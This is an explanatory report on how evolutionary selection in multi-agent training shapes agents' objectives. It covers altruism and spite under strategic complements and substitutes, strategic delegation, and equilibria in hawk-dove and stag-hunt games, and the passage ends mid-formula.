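# Evolutionary selection of AI agents' objectives in multi-agent training

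## How learning and selection work on two timescales

In multi-agent training, many AI agents learn by acting in a shared environment, so each agent's reward depends on what the others do. In some methods, developers also select among the agents by scoring each one, copying those that score well and discarding the rest. As a result, the population changes both because individual agents learn to act differently and because copies of some agents replace others. If the agents learn toward different goals, selection also changes which goals are common, so a goal can spread through the whole population even though no developer chose it.

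Economists developed most of the relevant theory to explain why people care about fairness, revenge and each other's welfare if natural selection, or its cultural equivalent, favors only material success. They built on evolutionary game theory, which John Maynard Smith and George Price founded in 1973 to explain why animals often settle contests by display instead of fighting.

The theory depends on distinguishing two quantities. The *material payoff* is the score that determines how many copies of an agent the next generation contains. The *objective* is what the agent's learning maximises. This is called a utility function in economics and a reward function in reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from a numerical reward). If the two coincide, the agent is selfish in the technical sense, but they can also differ. For example, the number of copies of an agent in a market simulation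 might depend on its trading profit, while its objective adds a bonus for its partner's profit. The agent's learning would take no account of how many copies are made.

### The loop

1. Draw agents from the population and put them in groups to play a game. Each agent's objective stays fixed while it plays.
2. Let the agents learn. Each one shifts towards behaviour that does well on its own objective, while its partners do the same, until behaviour settles.
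3. Record the material payoff that each agent earns.
4. Copy the agents with high material payoffs in place of those with low ones, and make small random changes (mutations) to the objectives of some copies.
5. Start again with the new population.

Agents' objectives determine how they play, their play determines their material payoffs, and those payoffs determine which objectives spread. Economists call this way of modelling the *indirect evolutionary approach*, because selection acts on an objective only through the behaviour it produces.

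Learning is faster than copying in this loop. Alger and Weibull (2018) explain in *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*, a survey of the economic literature, that theorists usually handle this difference in speed by comparing material payoffs only at an equilibrium, where nobody wants to change behaviour given their current preferences. These theorists claim only that if behaviour has settled, no rare newcomer should be able to do better, which does not commit them to the view that populations always reach an equilibrium. The assumption that behaviour has settled can fail, for instance if selection acts before the agents have finished learning.

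In machine learning the closest counterpart is *population-based training*, which runs a genetic algorithm over a population of neural networks while each network trains. Normally the algorithm searches for good hyperparameters, the settings that an engineer would otherwise tune by hand. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, put the agents' objectives into the search as well. They kept 50 agents and drew groups of five from them to play two games about shared resources, Harvest and Cleanup, in episodes of 1,000 steps. Each agent *i* learned from the sum of two rewards:

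r_i = r_i^E + u_i

Here r_i^E is the reward from the game, and u_i is an internal reward that a tiny neural network computes from how well all five players are doing. The network's *reward weights* evolved, as did the learning rate and a setting that controls how much the agent explores.

Selection used only the game reward. An agent's material payoff was a running average of its total game reward per episode, in which each new episode had a weight of 0.001. The algorithm waited four million steps before it could copy or replace an agent, so that this average would be accurate. This wait implements the assumption that learning and selection work on two timescales. Mutations, at a rate of 0.1, then raised or lowered the learning rate by 20 percent and the reward weights by 0.1.

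Unlike in the textbook loop, a copy in population-based training also inherits its parent's trained policy network. Biologists would call this Lamarckian inheritance, because the parent passes on what it learned in its lifetime. A set of reward weights can therefore spread partly because it happens to be paired with a well-trained policy. Wang and colleagues tried to remove this confound in one version of their system by evolving the reward and policy networks in separate populations.

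### What the copies inherit

Copying can pass on other things besides objectives. The simplest is an *action*, a single move such as taking six fish from the lake. A *policy*, which game theorists call a strategy, is a rule that maps situations to actions. The standard example is tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then repeats whatever the partner did last. An *objective* only ranks outcomes, so the agent has to find its policy by learning. A *learning rule* is broader because it also includes how the agent searches.

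In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021) describe a learning rule as having a distribution of starting strategies, a procedure for generating alternatives to the current strategy, one or more objectives, and a rule for which objective currently takes priority. Their selfish learner has one objective, to raise its own payoff. It tries a slight variation on its strategy and keeps the variation if that payoff would rise. They compare it with fairness-mediated team learning, which aims both to raise the sum of the two players' payoffs and to shrink the difference between them. This rule tends to prioritize the sum when the payoffs are close and fairness as the difference grows.

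The distinction matters because selection on strategies is known to tend to produce agents that look selfish, while selection on objectives may not. A strategy can resist every mutant only if it is a best reply to itself in material payoff. As Alger and Weibull observe, a population that has settled on such a strategy behaves just like one whose members freely choose whatever maximises their own material payoff. An agent with an inherited objective adapts to its partner while the partner adapts to it, so this argument no longer holds without further assumptions.

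The formal distinction between an objective and a fixed strategy is less sharp than this suggests. An agent whose objective penalises any departure from one strategy will use that strategy whatever other agents do, so a fixed strategy is a special case of an objective.

### Three games

Most of the theory uses a few small games in which two players each choose between a cooperative and an uncooperative move. By convention, R is the payoff when both cooperate and P is the payoff when neither does. If only one player cooperates, that player gets S and the other gets T. The numbers below are examples.

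| Game | R: both cooperate | S: cooperate alone | T: defect alone | P: both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| Hawk-dove | 1 | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| Stag hunt | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the *prisoner's dilemma* shown here, a player who cooperates gives up 1 so that its partner gains 2. Whatever the partner does, a player who wants only its own payoff gets 1 more by defecting. If both players reason this way, they reach the hawkish outcome, mutual defection, and get 0 each. They would have gotten 1 each from the cooperative outcome, in which both cooperate.

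The *hawk-dove game* describes a contest over a resource, worth 2 in this example. Two doves share it. A hawk takes all of it from a dove. Two hawks fight, each wins half the time, and the loser suffers an injury worth -4, so each loses 1 on average. Economists also know the game as chicken (two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses face) or snowdrift (two stranded drivers each hope the other will shovel). The important difference from the prisoner's dilemma is that the best response to aggression is to give way. In a population, the hawkish outcome is frequent fighting and the cooperative outcome is sharing.

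The *stag hunt* has a milder conflict. A hunter who goes for hare catches one whatever the other does, but catching a stag takes two hunters. *Evolutionarily stable preferences* (Alger, 2022) uses this version, with a payoff of 1 for hare and a larger payoff for a shared stag. Hunting stag together is the cooperative outcome. In the bad outcome, both hunt hare out of caution because they lack confidence in each other. That is hard to call hawkish, since neither is pressing a claim against the other.

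### Equilibrium, stability and growth

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player would gain by switching alone. One hawk facing one dove is an example, because the hawk's payoff would fall from 2 to 1 if it shared, and the dove's would fall from 0 to −1 if it fought.

"Gain" here means gain on the player's own objective, which need not be the material payoff. Suppose an agent's objective is its own material payoff plus α times its partner's. The number α, called the *care weight*, is positive for an altruistic agent, negative for a spiteful one, and zero for a selfish one. In the prisoner's dilemma above, cooperating costs the agent 1 and adds 2α to its objective through the partner, so it cooperates whenever α exceeds one half. Two such agents both cooperate, which is a Nash equilibrium under their own objectives. But when one of them plays a selfish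 agent, it gets a material payoff of −1 while the selfish agent gets 2. Changing an agent's objective can therefore change the equilibrium and the material payoffs.

*Evolutionary stability* concerns a whole population. Nearly everyone is of one type, the *resident*, and a small share ε are of another, the *mutant*. Write π(x, y) for the material payoff of strategy x against strategy y. If pairs form at random, the resident strategy x is stable against y when, for every sufficiently small ε,

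(1 − ε) π(x, x) + ε π(x, y) > (1 − ε) π(y, x) + ε π(y, y)

Because mutants are rare, the first term on each side nearly always determines which strategy does better, and the second matters only when the first terms are equal. In the stag hunt, a population of stag hunters is stable, since a lone hare hunter gets 1 while the others get 2. But stability does not guarantee a good outcome. A population of hare hunters is also stable, since a lone stag hunter gets nothing.

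A given pair of objectives may allow several equilibria, so the definition of stability for objectives must specify which equilibria count. Alger and Weibull call a resident objective stable against a mutant one only if residents earn strictly more in every equilibrium of the mixed population, for all small mutant shares ε. They call it unstable if some mutant earns more in at least one equilibrium, however rare the mutant is. Some objectives are neither. Whether an objective is stable also depends on which mutants the modeller allows, so a claim that an objective is evolutionarily stable always means that it is stable against some stated set of alternatives.

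The *replicator dynamic* adds movement. If type i makes up a share s_i of the population and earns π_i, while the population average is π̄, then

ds_i/dt = s_i (π_i − π̄)

A type's share of the population grows when it earns more than average and shrinks when it earns less. In a hawk-dove game that starts with 10 percent hawks, a hawk averages 1.7 and a dove 0.9, so hawks multiply. Their advantage shrinks as they meet each other more often, and it vanishes when half the population are hawks. Selection on two fixed actions is enough to produce this hawkish outcome, in which everyone averages 0.5, half of what an all-dove population would earn.

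### Where the idea came from

The economic line of research has precursors in the 1970s, including work by Gary Becker and Jack Hirshleifer. Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, gives the example of blushing. A blush may embarrass someone by revealing a lie, but a person known to blush has a great advantage wherever people need to trust each other. In Frank's model, tastes emerge according to how well they solve problems like this, in which people must commit to a course of action that they will later want to abandon. Thomas Schelling had argued in 1960 that such commitments can be a strategic asset, and Frank added that a preference can create the commitment.

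Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari turned this into a method in 1992. They proposed deriving preferences as the evolutionarily stable result of selection, rather than treating them as given. In their example, a two-player game in which players knew each other's preferences, a taste for reciprocity was stable. In *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives*, Güth (1995) asked why people retaliate when the damage is already done, and answered that mutants with an incentive to reciprocate can reproduce more successfully. In a 1998 paper, Güth and Hartmut Kliemt named the method the indirect evolutionary approach and found that trustworthiness can be stable if others can observe it. Samuelson (2001) presented the subject to readers of the *Journal of Economic Theory* in *Introduction to the evolution of preferences*.

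Computer scientists came to the two-level loop with learning algorithms that needed a source of feedback. In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, Ackley and Littman (1992) asked whether learning could occur with natural selection as the only feedback. They simulated a world of artificial organisms and found that learning and evolution together produced surviving populations more successfully than either did alone. Population-based training later made the combination practical.

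McAvoy and colleagues connect the two traditions. They place their study near the indirect evolutionary approach and note that economists usually model how preferences evolve without describing how preferences affect the way individuals learn. That omission matters more for AI agents than it does in economics, because an AI agent's objective shapes its behavior through learning.

### Two reasons why the winning objective can differ from the material payoff

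Selection for material payoff might not always produce agents whose objective is material payoff, for two different reasons that are easy to confuse.

The first has to do with the limits of the learner. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, posed what researchers now call the optimal reward problem. Take a learning agent A, a range of environments, and a fitness function F that scores the whole history h of the agent's life. The optimal reward function is the one that gives the highest expected score when A learns from it:

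r* = argmax E[F(h)], over all reward functions r that A could use

The definition is relative to the agent. Give the same environments to a better learner and r* may change.

In the first experiment by Singh and his co-authors, an agent lives on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. It scores one point for every step on which it is not hungry and nothing for drinking, but it cannot eat while thirsty. They tried 3,240 reward functions, each over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. The best one gave 1.0 for being fed but thirsty, 0.5 for being fed and not thirsty, −0.01 for being hungry only, and −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty. A hungry agent's reward was therefore 0.04 lower when it was also thirsty, although thirst has no direct effect on the score. Every reward function that beat the best one that did not depend on thirst penalised thirst, and the size of the penalty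 mattered a good deal. Some reward functions made not being thirsty so attractive that they lowered the agent's score.

The agent used Q-learning, which converges on an optimal policy given unlimited time. The thirst penalty presumably helps because the agent's life is finite, and the penalty teaches it sooner that water matters. The subtitle of Sorg's (2011) dissertation, *The Optimal Reward Problem*, reflects this point by referring to the design of effective reward for "bounded agents".

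Singh's experiments had only one agent on the grid. Alger and Weibull report that in such one-person problems, a selfish objective is stable against every objective that leads to different behaviour, provided that agents optimise and perceive their situation without error. Singh's agents had to learn by trial and error, so they did not optimise from the start. *Recent Developments in Evolution*, an economics survey, lists related causes, such as being unable to do the required calculations in time, and treats them as a separate line of work from the indirect evolutionary approach.

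The second reason is that an objective can raise an agent's earnings by changing what other agents do. This reason applies even to perfect learners, and it is the central one for multi-agent training. In Alger's example, two agents fish in the same lake. An agent that puts in effort x while its partner puts in y earns (10 − y/2)x − x². Two selfish agents each choose an effort of 4 and earn 16. If a spiteful mutant with a care weight of −1/2 appears, and each agent can see the other's objective, the mutant fishes harder, at about 4.52. Its selfish partner, with fewer fish left to catch, cuts back to about 3.87. The mutant earns about 16.02 and its partner 14.98, so spite can invade.

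The mutant's advantage comes entirely from its partner lowering its choice below 4. If the partner had stayed at 4, the spiteful agent would have chosen 4.5 and earned 15.75, less than a selfish agent gets. This particular mutant can invade the population but not take it over, because two spiteful agents who meet earn only about 14.81 each. On these figures, it stops spreading at around 13 percent of the population, and by then the average payoff has fallen below 16 for both types.

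A learner's objective can also move its partner towards cooperation, even if the partner cannot read that objective directly. McAvoy and colleagues let pairs of learners play the prisoner's dilemma above over many rounds. When both were selfish, only about 6 percent of runs ended in mutual cooperation, and the great majority ended in mutual defection. When one of the two used fairness-mediated team learning, most runs ended in cooperation, even though the other was still selfish. The team learner starts to cooperate occasionally, at the expense of its own payoff, and arrives at a strategy that rewards its partner for cooperating. The selfish learner then moves towards cooperation because doing so raises its own payoff. Under the replicator dynamic, with enough time for learning, team learners spread from one in a thousand to nearly the whole population. This spread required both halves of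 their objective, since learners that pursued only the joint total tended to cooperate unconditionally, and their selfish partners went on defecting.

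## When agents can see each other's objectives

In the fishing example, the spiteful mutant gained because its selfish partner fished less. A selfish agent might try to win the same concession by threatening to fish at the mutant's level, 4.52, but the threat would fail. If the partner believed it and cut back to 3.87, the selfish agent would do best by fishing at 4.03, and a partner who knows this has no reason to cut back so far. The spiteful agent doesn't need to make a threat, because fishing at 4.52 best serves its objective when its partner fishes at 3.87. Its objective works as a commitment, provided that the partner can see the objective or learn its effects. This requires no planning, because the mutant's care weight stays fixed while it learns how much to fish.

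### The externality game

Bester and Güth (1998), in *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?*, studied this effect in a game that later work has used again and again. Two agents each choose an action a, which might be effort, output or investment. Agent i's material payoff is

π_i = a_i (k·a_j + m − a_i)

The positive number m sets the basic return to acting, and k sets how much the partner's action adds to or subtracts from that return. DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, describe k as the externality, the effect of one agent's action on the other's payoff, and this report uses their name for the game, the externality game. In the lake case, m = 10 and k = −1/2. With k = −1, the game is the textbook model of two firms selling the same good, in which each unit one firm sells lowers the price for both. A positive k describes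 teammates whose efforts make each other more productive.

As before, an agent's objective adds α times its partner's payoff to its own:

V_i = π_i + α_i π_j

Setting the derivative of V_i with respect to a_i to zero gives agent i's best action for any action of its partner:

a_i = m/2 + [k(1 + α_i)/2]·a_j

This is a straight line, and the term in square brackets is its slope. Call it the *reaction slope*, R′: the amount by which an agent's best action changes when its partner's action rises by one unit. The care weight affects behaviour only through this slope. The learned equilibrium is the point where the two agents' lines cross:

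a_i = m[2 + k(1 + α_i)] / [4 − k²(1 + α_i)(1 + α_j)]

Agents can reach this equilibrium without solving for it. For example, when m = 1 and k = 1/2, two selfish agents each choose 0.667 in equilibrium. If one of them is then given a care weight of 1/3 and they take turns adjusting, the altruist moves to 0.722, its partner to 0.681, the altruist to 0.727 and the partner to 0.682. The last two values are the new equilibrium to three decimals. The altruist's objective has changed the partner's choice, even though the partner reacted only to the altruist's actions.

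Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) make this point in general in *The dynamic evolution of preferences*. If every reaction slope is safely below one in absolute value, agents who reply to their partner's last action converge to the unique equilibrium, even if they don't know each other's types at first. Objectives can therefore count as visible if the same agents stay together long enough to learn how the other responds, and selection waits until they have, even if neither can read the other's reward function.

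### The weight at which selection stops

Suppose every resident has care weight α and has settled on action a. A mutant with a slightly different weight will settle on a slightly different action, say one small unit higher than a. The mutant's material payoff changes for two reasons.

The change in the mutant's own action changes its payoff by k·a + m − 2a per unit. Residents stopped adjusting their actions where this quantity plus α·k·a equals zero, so the quantity equals −α·k·a.

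The partner also moves, by R′ units. Each unit of the partner's action is worth k·a to the mutant, which makes R′·k·a in total.

If the two effects do not cancel, some mutant can earn more than the residents. They cancel when

R′·k·a = α·k·a, so α = R′

Since R′ is itself k(1 + α)/2 in this game, solving for α gives the stable care weight:

α* = k / (2 − k)

At this weight, a mutant's payoff against a resident is a parabola in the mutant's action that peaks at the residents' action. A mutant with any other weight takes a different action and so earns strictly less.

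Bester and Güth had allowed only weights between 0 and 1. They found the positive solution for k above zero, but for k below zero they found that selfishness was stable, because their range of weights excluded the spiteful mutants that could have destabilized it. Possajennikov (2000), in *On the evolutionary stability of altruistic and spiteful preferences*, and Bolle (2000), in *Is altruism evolutionarily stable? And envy and malevolence?*, removed this restriction. With negative weights allowed, the formula holds for both positive and negative k.

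For the lake, it gives a care weight of −1/5. The earlier mutant, at −1/2, was too spiteful to take over. A mutant with a weight of −1/5 takes over completely, and everyone then earns 15.63 instead of 16.

### Complements, substitutes and the sign of the externality

The factor k·a appeared on both sides of the condition and canceled. A similar cancellation occurs in any symmetric game with smooth payoffs. Let e be the effect on an agent's payoff of one more unit of its partner's action. At the residents' equilibrium, one more unit of an agent's own action directly changes its payoff by −α·e, and the partner's response changes it by R′·e. At a stable weight these two effects must sum to zero, so α* = R′ for any nonzero e.

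*A generalization of Hamilton's rules* (Alger and Weibull, 2012) extended the analysis from the externality game to this wider class, in which each pair of care weights has a single equilibrium. Alger writes their condition as α·x₁ = x₂. When an agent's care weight rises, x₁ is the change in its own equilibrium action and x₂ is the change in its partner's. The ratio of the two is the reaction slope.

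Economists call actions *strategic complements* if more of one agent's action makes the other want to do more, and *strategic substitutes* if it makes the other want to do less. The reaction slope is positive for complements and negative for substitutes, so complements select for altruism and substitutes select for spite, whether the agents' actions help or harm each other.

This is hard to see in the externality game, because k sets both the externality and the slope. A shared fund with diminishing returns separates them. Two agents contribute x_1 and x_2, which add up to S, and agent i earns 2S − S²/2 − x_i²/2. Each agent's contribution helps its partner, but it also reduces how much the partner's own contribution adds, so the partner gives less. The actions are therefore substitutes, and selection favours spite, with a stable care weight of about −0.38. A spiteful agent gives little, and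 its partner makes up part of the difference. At the stable weight each agent contributes 0.553 and earns 1.447, whereas selfish agents would each contribute 0.667 and earn 1.556.

The opposite combination occurs in an arms race, where each side's weapons threaten the other and provoke it to buy more. If an altruist buys fewer weapons, its rival responds by buying fewer too, which benefits the altruist. Selection therefore favours some care for the other side, even though each side's purchases harm the other.

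At a stable care weight, material payoffs determine the sign of the reaction slope, and the care weight affects only how steep the slope is. This limits the circularity in the rule, which explains the care weight by a slope that itself depends on the care weight. A stable weight equals its own reaction slope, so it lies above −1 if slopes are below one in size, as they must be for back-and-forth learning to settle. The slope, k(1 + α)/2, then has the same sign as k. Possajennikov's *On Evolutionary Stability of Spiteful Preferences* treats complementarity as a product of the evolved preferences, and an agent spiteful enough to have α below −1 would reverse the slope's sign and turn complements into substitutes.

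Alger reviews similar models from biology, by John McNamara and colleagues and by Peter Taylor and Troy Day. In these models, animals inherit a rule for responding to their partner's last move, rather than an objective. The rule has an intercept and a slope, and the animals respond to each other in turn until their behaviour settles. A care weight in the externality game produces the same kind of rule. The biologists' stable values differ because they let both the intercept and the slope evolve and use a different payoff function. Still, the comparison shows that selection here acts on the response an objective produces.

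### Two cases with numbers

Set m = 1 and compare a team (k = 1/2) with a pair of competing firms (k = −1). The stable care weights are 1/3 and −1/3. In a population where everyone has the same weight, each agent chooses m/[2 − k(1 + α)], which gives these figures:

| Population | Action, k = 1/2 | Payoff, k = 1/2 | Action, k = −1 | Payoff, k = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish (α = 0) | 0.667 | 0.444 | 0.333 | 0.111 |
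| Stable (α = 1/3 or −1/3) | 0.750 | 0.469 | 0.375 | 0.094 |
| Fully altruistic (α = 1) | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.125 |

Full altruism gives the highest payoff that a pair can share equally, because each agent then maximises the sum of the two payoffs. In the team, selection closes a little under half the gap between the selfish payoff and this optimum. Between the firms, selection pushes the payoff below the selfish one.

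In both games, the agents put in more effort than selfish agents would. Extra effort helps a teammate and hurts a competitor, so it comes from altruism in the team game and from spite in the competitive one. Measuring effort alone would not distinguish altruism from spite.

When one altruist with a weight of 1/3 enters a selfish team population, it earns 0.446 with its selfish partner, slightly more than the 0.444 that selfish agents earn with each other. Its partner earns even more, 0.465, but altruists still spread because they are rare at first, so few selfish agents have an altruistic partner. As altruists become common, they meet each other more often and earn 0.469 when they do, so their average earnings stay higher until the selfish agents are gone.

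A spiteful firm that puts a weight of −1/3 on its rival's profit raises its output to 0.4 against a selfish firm, which cuts its own output to 0.3. The spiteful firm earns 0.12 and the selfish firm 0.09. Two spiteful firms earn only 0.094 each when they meet, but this is still more than a selfish firm earns against a spiteful one. Spiteful firms therefore earn more than selfish ones whatever their share of the population, although average profit falls as they spread.

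Full altruism is unstable because altruists concede too much to selfish agents. A selfish firm that meets a fully altruistic one produces 0.5 and earns 0.25, double what each firm earns when both are altruistic. The altruist produces nothing because any output would lower joint profit, which it aims to maximize. Exploitation is milder in the team, where a selfish mutant earns 0.510 and the altruists earn 0.500.

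DiGiovanni and colleagues point out that the stable weight approaches the efficient weight of 1 as k approaches 1. In this game, however, the stable payoff is a fraction 1 − k²/4 of the best shared payoff, so it falls towards three quarters of the optimum as k nears 1. The agents' actions then reinforce each other so strongly that even a small gap between the stable and efficient weights matters a great deal. Selfish agents would still do far worse. At k = 0.9 they would get about 33 percent of the optimum, against 80 percent at the stable weight. For negative k, the same formula gives a stable payoff below what selfish agents would get, and spiteful competition drives it to zero as k approaches −2.

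Results about shared altruism in other games support the same conclusion. *Comparative statics of altruism and spite* (Milchtaich, 2012) finds that, at equilibria that are stable in a suitable sense, the joint material payoff never falls when everyone becomes more altruistic. But selection depends on how well a mutant does compared with the residents around it, not on how well one whole population does compared with another.

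### How far the result generalises

Care weights are only one way an objective can differ from the material payoff. An agent might also overrate its own ability, care about status, or get a bonus for being busy. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, write an objective as the material payoff plus any smooth distortion, with a strength τ that can be positive, negative or zero. They show that in almost every game with continuous actions, and for almost every kind of distortion, some nonzero τ gives the agent a higher material payoff than zero does.

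Their argument is that distorting an agent's objective affects its payoff in two ways. The agent departs from its own best action, which lowers its payoff, and its partner responds, which may help or harm it. Near τ = 0 the direct loss is negligible, because payoffs are flat around a best action, but the effect of the partner's response need not be small. In the example of the two firms, a spiteful weight of −0.1 would lower an agent's payoff by 0.0003 if its selfish rival did not change its action. Once the rival has adapted, the agent's payoff is 0.0034 higher than it would be without spite.

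"Almost every" here means that a small change to the payoffs removes any exception. One exception is a game without strategic interaction, since the partner has nothing to respond to. The theorem does not determine whether slight altruism or slight spite is profitable, but if slight altruism is profitable in a game, slight spite is normally harmful there. It does show that selection cannot end in a purely selfish population under any process in which types with higher payoffs grow faster.

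That does not establish whether such a population settles, or where. Heifetz and colleagues answer both questions for a narrower class of games in their other paper. They treat each objective as a move in a larger "types game", whose payoffs are what agents with those objectives earn after learning. An objective dies out if agents with some alternative objective earn more against every possible partner. Once such objectives are gone, others do worse than an alternative against every remaining partner, and they die out too. If this continues until one objective is left, the population converges to it from any starting mix that includes every objective.

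In the externality game, this argument proves convergence to k/(2 − k) for k between −2/5 and 1/2, excluding zero and the endpoints. The two cases above fall outside that range, one of them only just. Their stable weights resist every other care weight, but the proof does not guarantee that a population would reach them from an arbitrary starting point.

The same paper gives a formula for the sign of the surviving distortion, which is the product of three signs: whether the partner's action helps or harms, whether the actions are complements or substitutes, and whether the distortion makes an agent do more or less. A care weight makes an agent do more of whatever helps its partner, so the first and third signs always match and their product is positive. The result then depends only on whether the actions are complements or substitutes, which is the rule for altruism and spite.

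The externality does matter for other distortions. Suppose agents can misjudge the basic return m and act as if it were m + τ. In the externality game, the surviving τ is k²m/(4 − 2k − k²), which is positive for both teammates and competitors. Overconfident agents act more than accurate ones, which encourages teammates and deters competitors, and the overconfident agent gains in either case.

### Owners who hire managers

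Economists studying firms found the same mechanism before evolutionary theorists took it up. John Vickers in 1985, and Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd in 1987, analysed owners who care about profit but pay their managers partly for something else. Heifetz and colleagues note that their theorem applies directly to such *strategic delegation*, so that in almost every strategic interaction, a player gains by hiring a delegate whose preferences differ from the player's own.

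The two firms with k = −1 illustrate this. If both managers maximise profit, each firm earns 0.111. If one owner adds a bonus of 0.25 for every unit sold, its manager sells 0.5 and the rival's manager cuts back to 0.25. The first owner's profit rises to 0.125 and the rival's drops to 0.063 (these profits exclude the bonus, which is a transfer within the firm). The rival can respond with its own bonus. When neither owner can gain by changing its scheme, both pay a bonus of 0.2 per unit and both firms sell 0.4. Each then earns 0.08, less than the 0.111 it would earn if neither owner could distort its manager's incentives. Firms that compete on price are usually in a game of complements, where an owner gains by giving its manager a reason to keep prices up.

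A sales bonus has the same mathematical form as overconfidence about the return to selling, so these figures are also the evolutionary result for overconfident agents. Although an owner chooses the distortion with foresight and selection only keeps what happened to earn more, both processes compare objectives by material payoff, so they stop at the same point. Visibility matters because a bonus can deter a rival only if the rival knows about it, or learns of it from the manager's conduct, before deciding how much to sell.

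### What the result assumes

The condition α* = R′ depends on partners responding to an individual agent's objective. DiGiovanni and colleagues keep this assumption, citing results that players who update their beliefs rationally over repeated interactions can, under certain conditions, learn each other's utility functions. They concede that the assumption is substantive, since players often have an incentive to send deceptive signals about what they want. If partners can neither see nor learn an agent's objective, it can't affect how they behave, and the argument that selection favors selfishness applies again.

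Agents must also play an equilibrium of the game that their objectives define, and the proofs generally require that there be only one. Heifetz and colleagues explain that this uniqueness requirement is hard to relax because infinitely repeated games typically have many equilibria close together. A slight change of objective can raise an agent's payoff under one way of selecting among them and lower it under another, so the theory makes no definite prediction. This is a serious gap for agents that meet many times, because the repeated contact that lets them learn each other's objectives also creates more equilibria. Requiring equilibrium play also excludes agents that fix an action and ignore their partner, although a partner's objective cannot make such agents change their action.

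The general argument also relies on small changes in an objective causing small changes in behaviour. When agents have only two moves, a small change in objective may not change behaviour at all. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, every care weight below one half leads to defection, so selection favours none of those weights over the others.

The answer depends most on the assumption about which objectives can arise. When the possible objectives are care weights, the two competing firms end with a payoff of 0.094, compared with 0.08 when they are sales bonuses. In the team, the payoffs are 0.469 and 0.463. The material game is the same in each comparison, but a care weight changes how steeply an agent responds to its partner and a bonus does not. Alger reports that Erol Akçay and colleagues found a similar pattern for complements with an objective that multiplies the two payoffs instead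 of adding them, and she considers it open whether the pattern extends to other families.

Tu and Juang (2018), in *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations*, allow every possible utility function for players drawn from separate populations, such as buyers and sellers. They agree that visible preferences work as commitments, but find that an outcome can be stable only if no alternative would make one player better off without making another worse off. The spiteful firms' outcome fails this test, since both would earn more if both produced less.

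## Hawkish and cooperative populations

In the lake and the two-firm market, each pair of objectives led to a single equilibrium, and selection moved that equilibrium in small steps. Many games have several equilibria, and an agent's objective can determine which one a pair reaches, so a new objective can cause a large, sudden change in payoffs. The population's evolution also depends on how learners choose among equilibria, which their objectives may not fully determine.

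### Fighters among selfish agents

In this version of the hawk-dove game, the prize is worth 4 and an injury subtracts 6 from an agent's payoff. Two agents that fight average −1 each, and two that hold back get 2 each. If only one fights, it gets 4 and its partner gets 0. As before, an agent's best reply is to do the opposite of what its partner does.

Two selfish agents therefore have three equilibria. In two of them, one agent fights and the other yields. In the third, each agent fights with probability 2/3, so its partner averages a payoff of 0.667 whether it fights or yields. Modellers often assume the third when nothing distinguishes the agents, because it is the only one in which both agents use the same strategy.

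Suppose selfish residents play this way and a *fighter* appears, a mutant whose objective includes such a large bonus for fighting that it fights whatever its partner does. A selfish partner that sees or learns the fighter's objective does best by yielding.

| Pair | Behaviour | Material payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Fighter and fighter | Both fight | −1 and −1 |
| Fighter and selfish agent | The selfish agent yields | 4 and 0 |
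| Two selfish agents | Each fights with probability 2/3 | 0.667 each |

A rare fighter earns 4 in nearly every encounter, six times what selfish agents earn with each other. As fighters multiply, they meet each other more often. If they make up a share h of the population, a fighter averages 4 − 5h and a selfish agent averages 0.667(1 − h). These payoffs are equal when h is 10/13, or about 77 percent, and everyone then averages 2/13, or about 0.154. The mean payoff falls from 0.667 because about 62 percent of encounters now end in a fight, up from 44 percent. Fighters can't take over the population, since a lone selfish agent among them earns 0 by yielding while they earn −1 from each other.

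The fighter gains from commitment, as the spiteful fishing agent did, but its partner gives up the whole prize instead of a small part of the catch. A milder taste for fighting may have the opposite effect. If an agent gets a bonus of 0.3 for fighting and plays the mixed equilibrium with a selfish partner, the partner must fight with probability 0.767 to keep the agent indifferent, and the agent's material payoff drops from 0.667 to 0.267. If the pair instead settles on the equilibrium where the agent fights and its partner yields, the agent earns 4. Fighting becomes the better choice against every partner only when the bonus exceeds 1. Below that level, selection could favour hawkishness or work against it, depending on which equilibrium pairs learn to play.

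### If selfish agents take turns

The starting payoff of 0.667 depends on the assumption that two selfish agents fight at random. They could instead take turns claiming the prize. Neither would gain by breaking the pattern, and each would average a payoff of 2 with no injuries.

This convention makes selfish agents harder to displace. They now average 2(1 − h), which equals the fighters' 4 − 5h when fighters make up two thirds of the population. The mean payoff at that point is 0.667, up from 0.154. But turn-taking doesn't keep fighters out, and the population loses more than before when they arrive, because its mean payoff falls from 2 to 0.667.

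Agents that learn in fixed pairs are probably closer to this case. McAvoy and colleagues simulated learners in the repeated snowdrift (hawk-dove) game. Two selfish learners often ended up with one always cooperating and the other always defecting, and which one cooperated depended on their initial strategies and on chance. In the game above, that pattern gives one agent 4 and the other 0. If each role is equally likely, selfish agents average 2 with each other, the same as when they take turns.

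Possajennikov (2002), in *Cooperative prisoners and aggressive chickens*, simulated both fast learning of strategies and slower selection on preferences. When agents knew each other's preferences in the chicken game, only "hawkish" and "selfish" preferences survived, and play was as efficient as the symmetric equilibrium. The journal version, *Cooperation and Competition*, reports that agents never ended up in mutual restraint. The turn-taking calculation also produces no mutual restraint, since every encounter is either a fight or a surrender, and its mean payoff of 0.667 is exactly what selfish agents would earn in the mixed equilibrium. The payoffs match for any prize V and larger injury loss C, because the share of fighters settles at V/C, which is also the probability of fighting in the mixed equilibrium.

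### Which equilibrium the learners reach

In the stag hunt, both agents prefer the same equilibrium but may fail to reach it. As before, a shared stag is worth 2 to each hunter and a hare is worth 1. Altruism does not remove the worse equilibrium, where both hunt hare, because even an agent that cares about its partner as much as itself will hunt hare if it is sure its partner will.

A care weight does change how confident the agent must be before it tries for stag. It prefers stag when the probability that its partner will hunt stag is above

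1 / [2(1 + α)]

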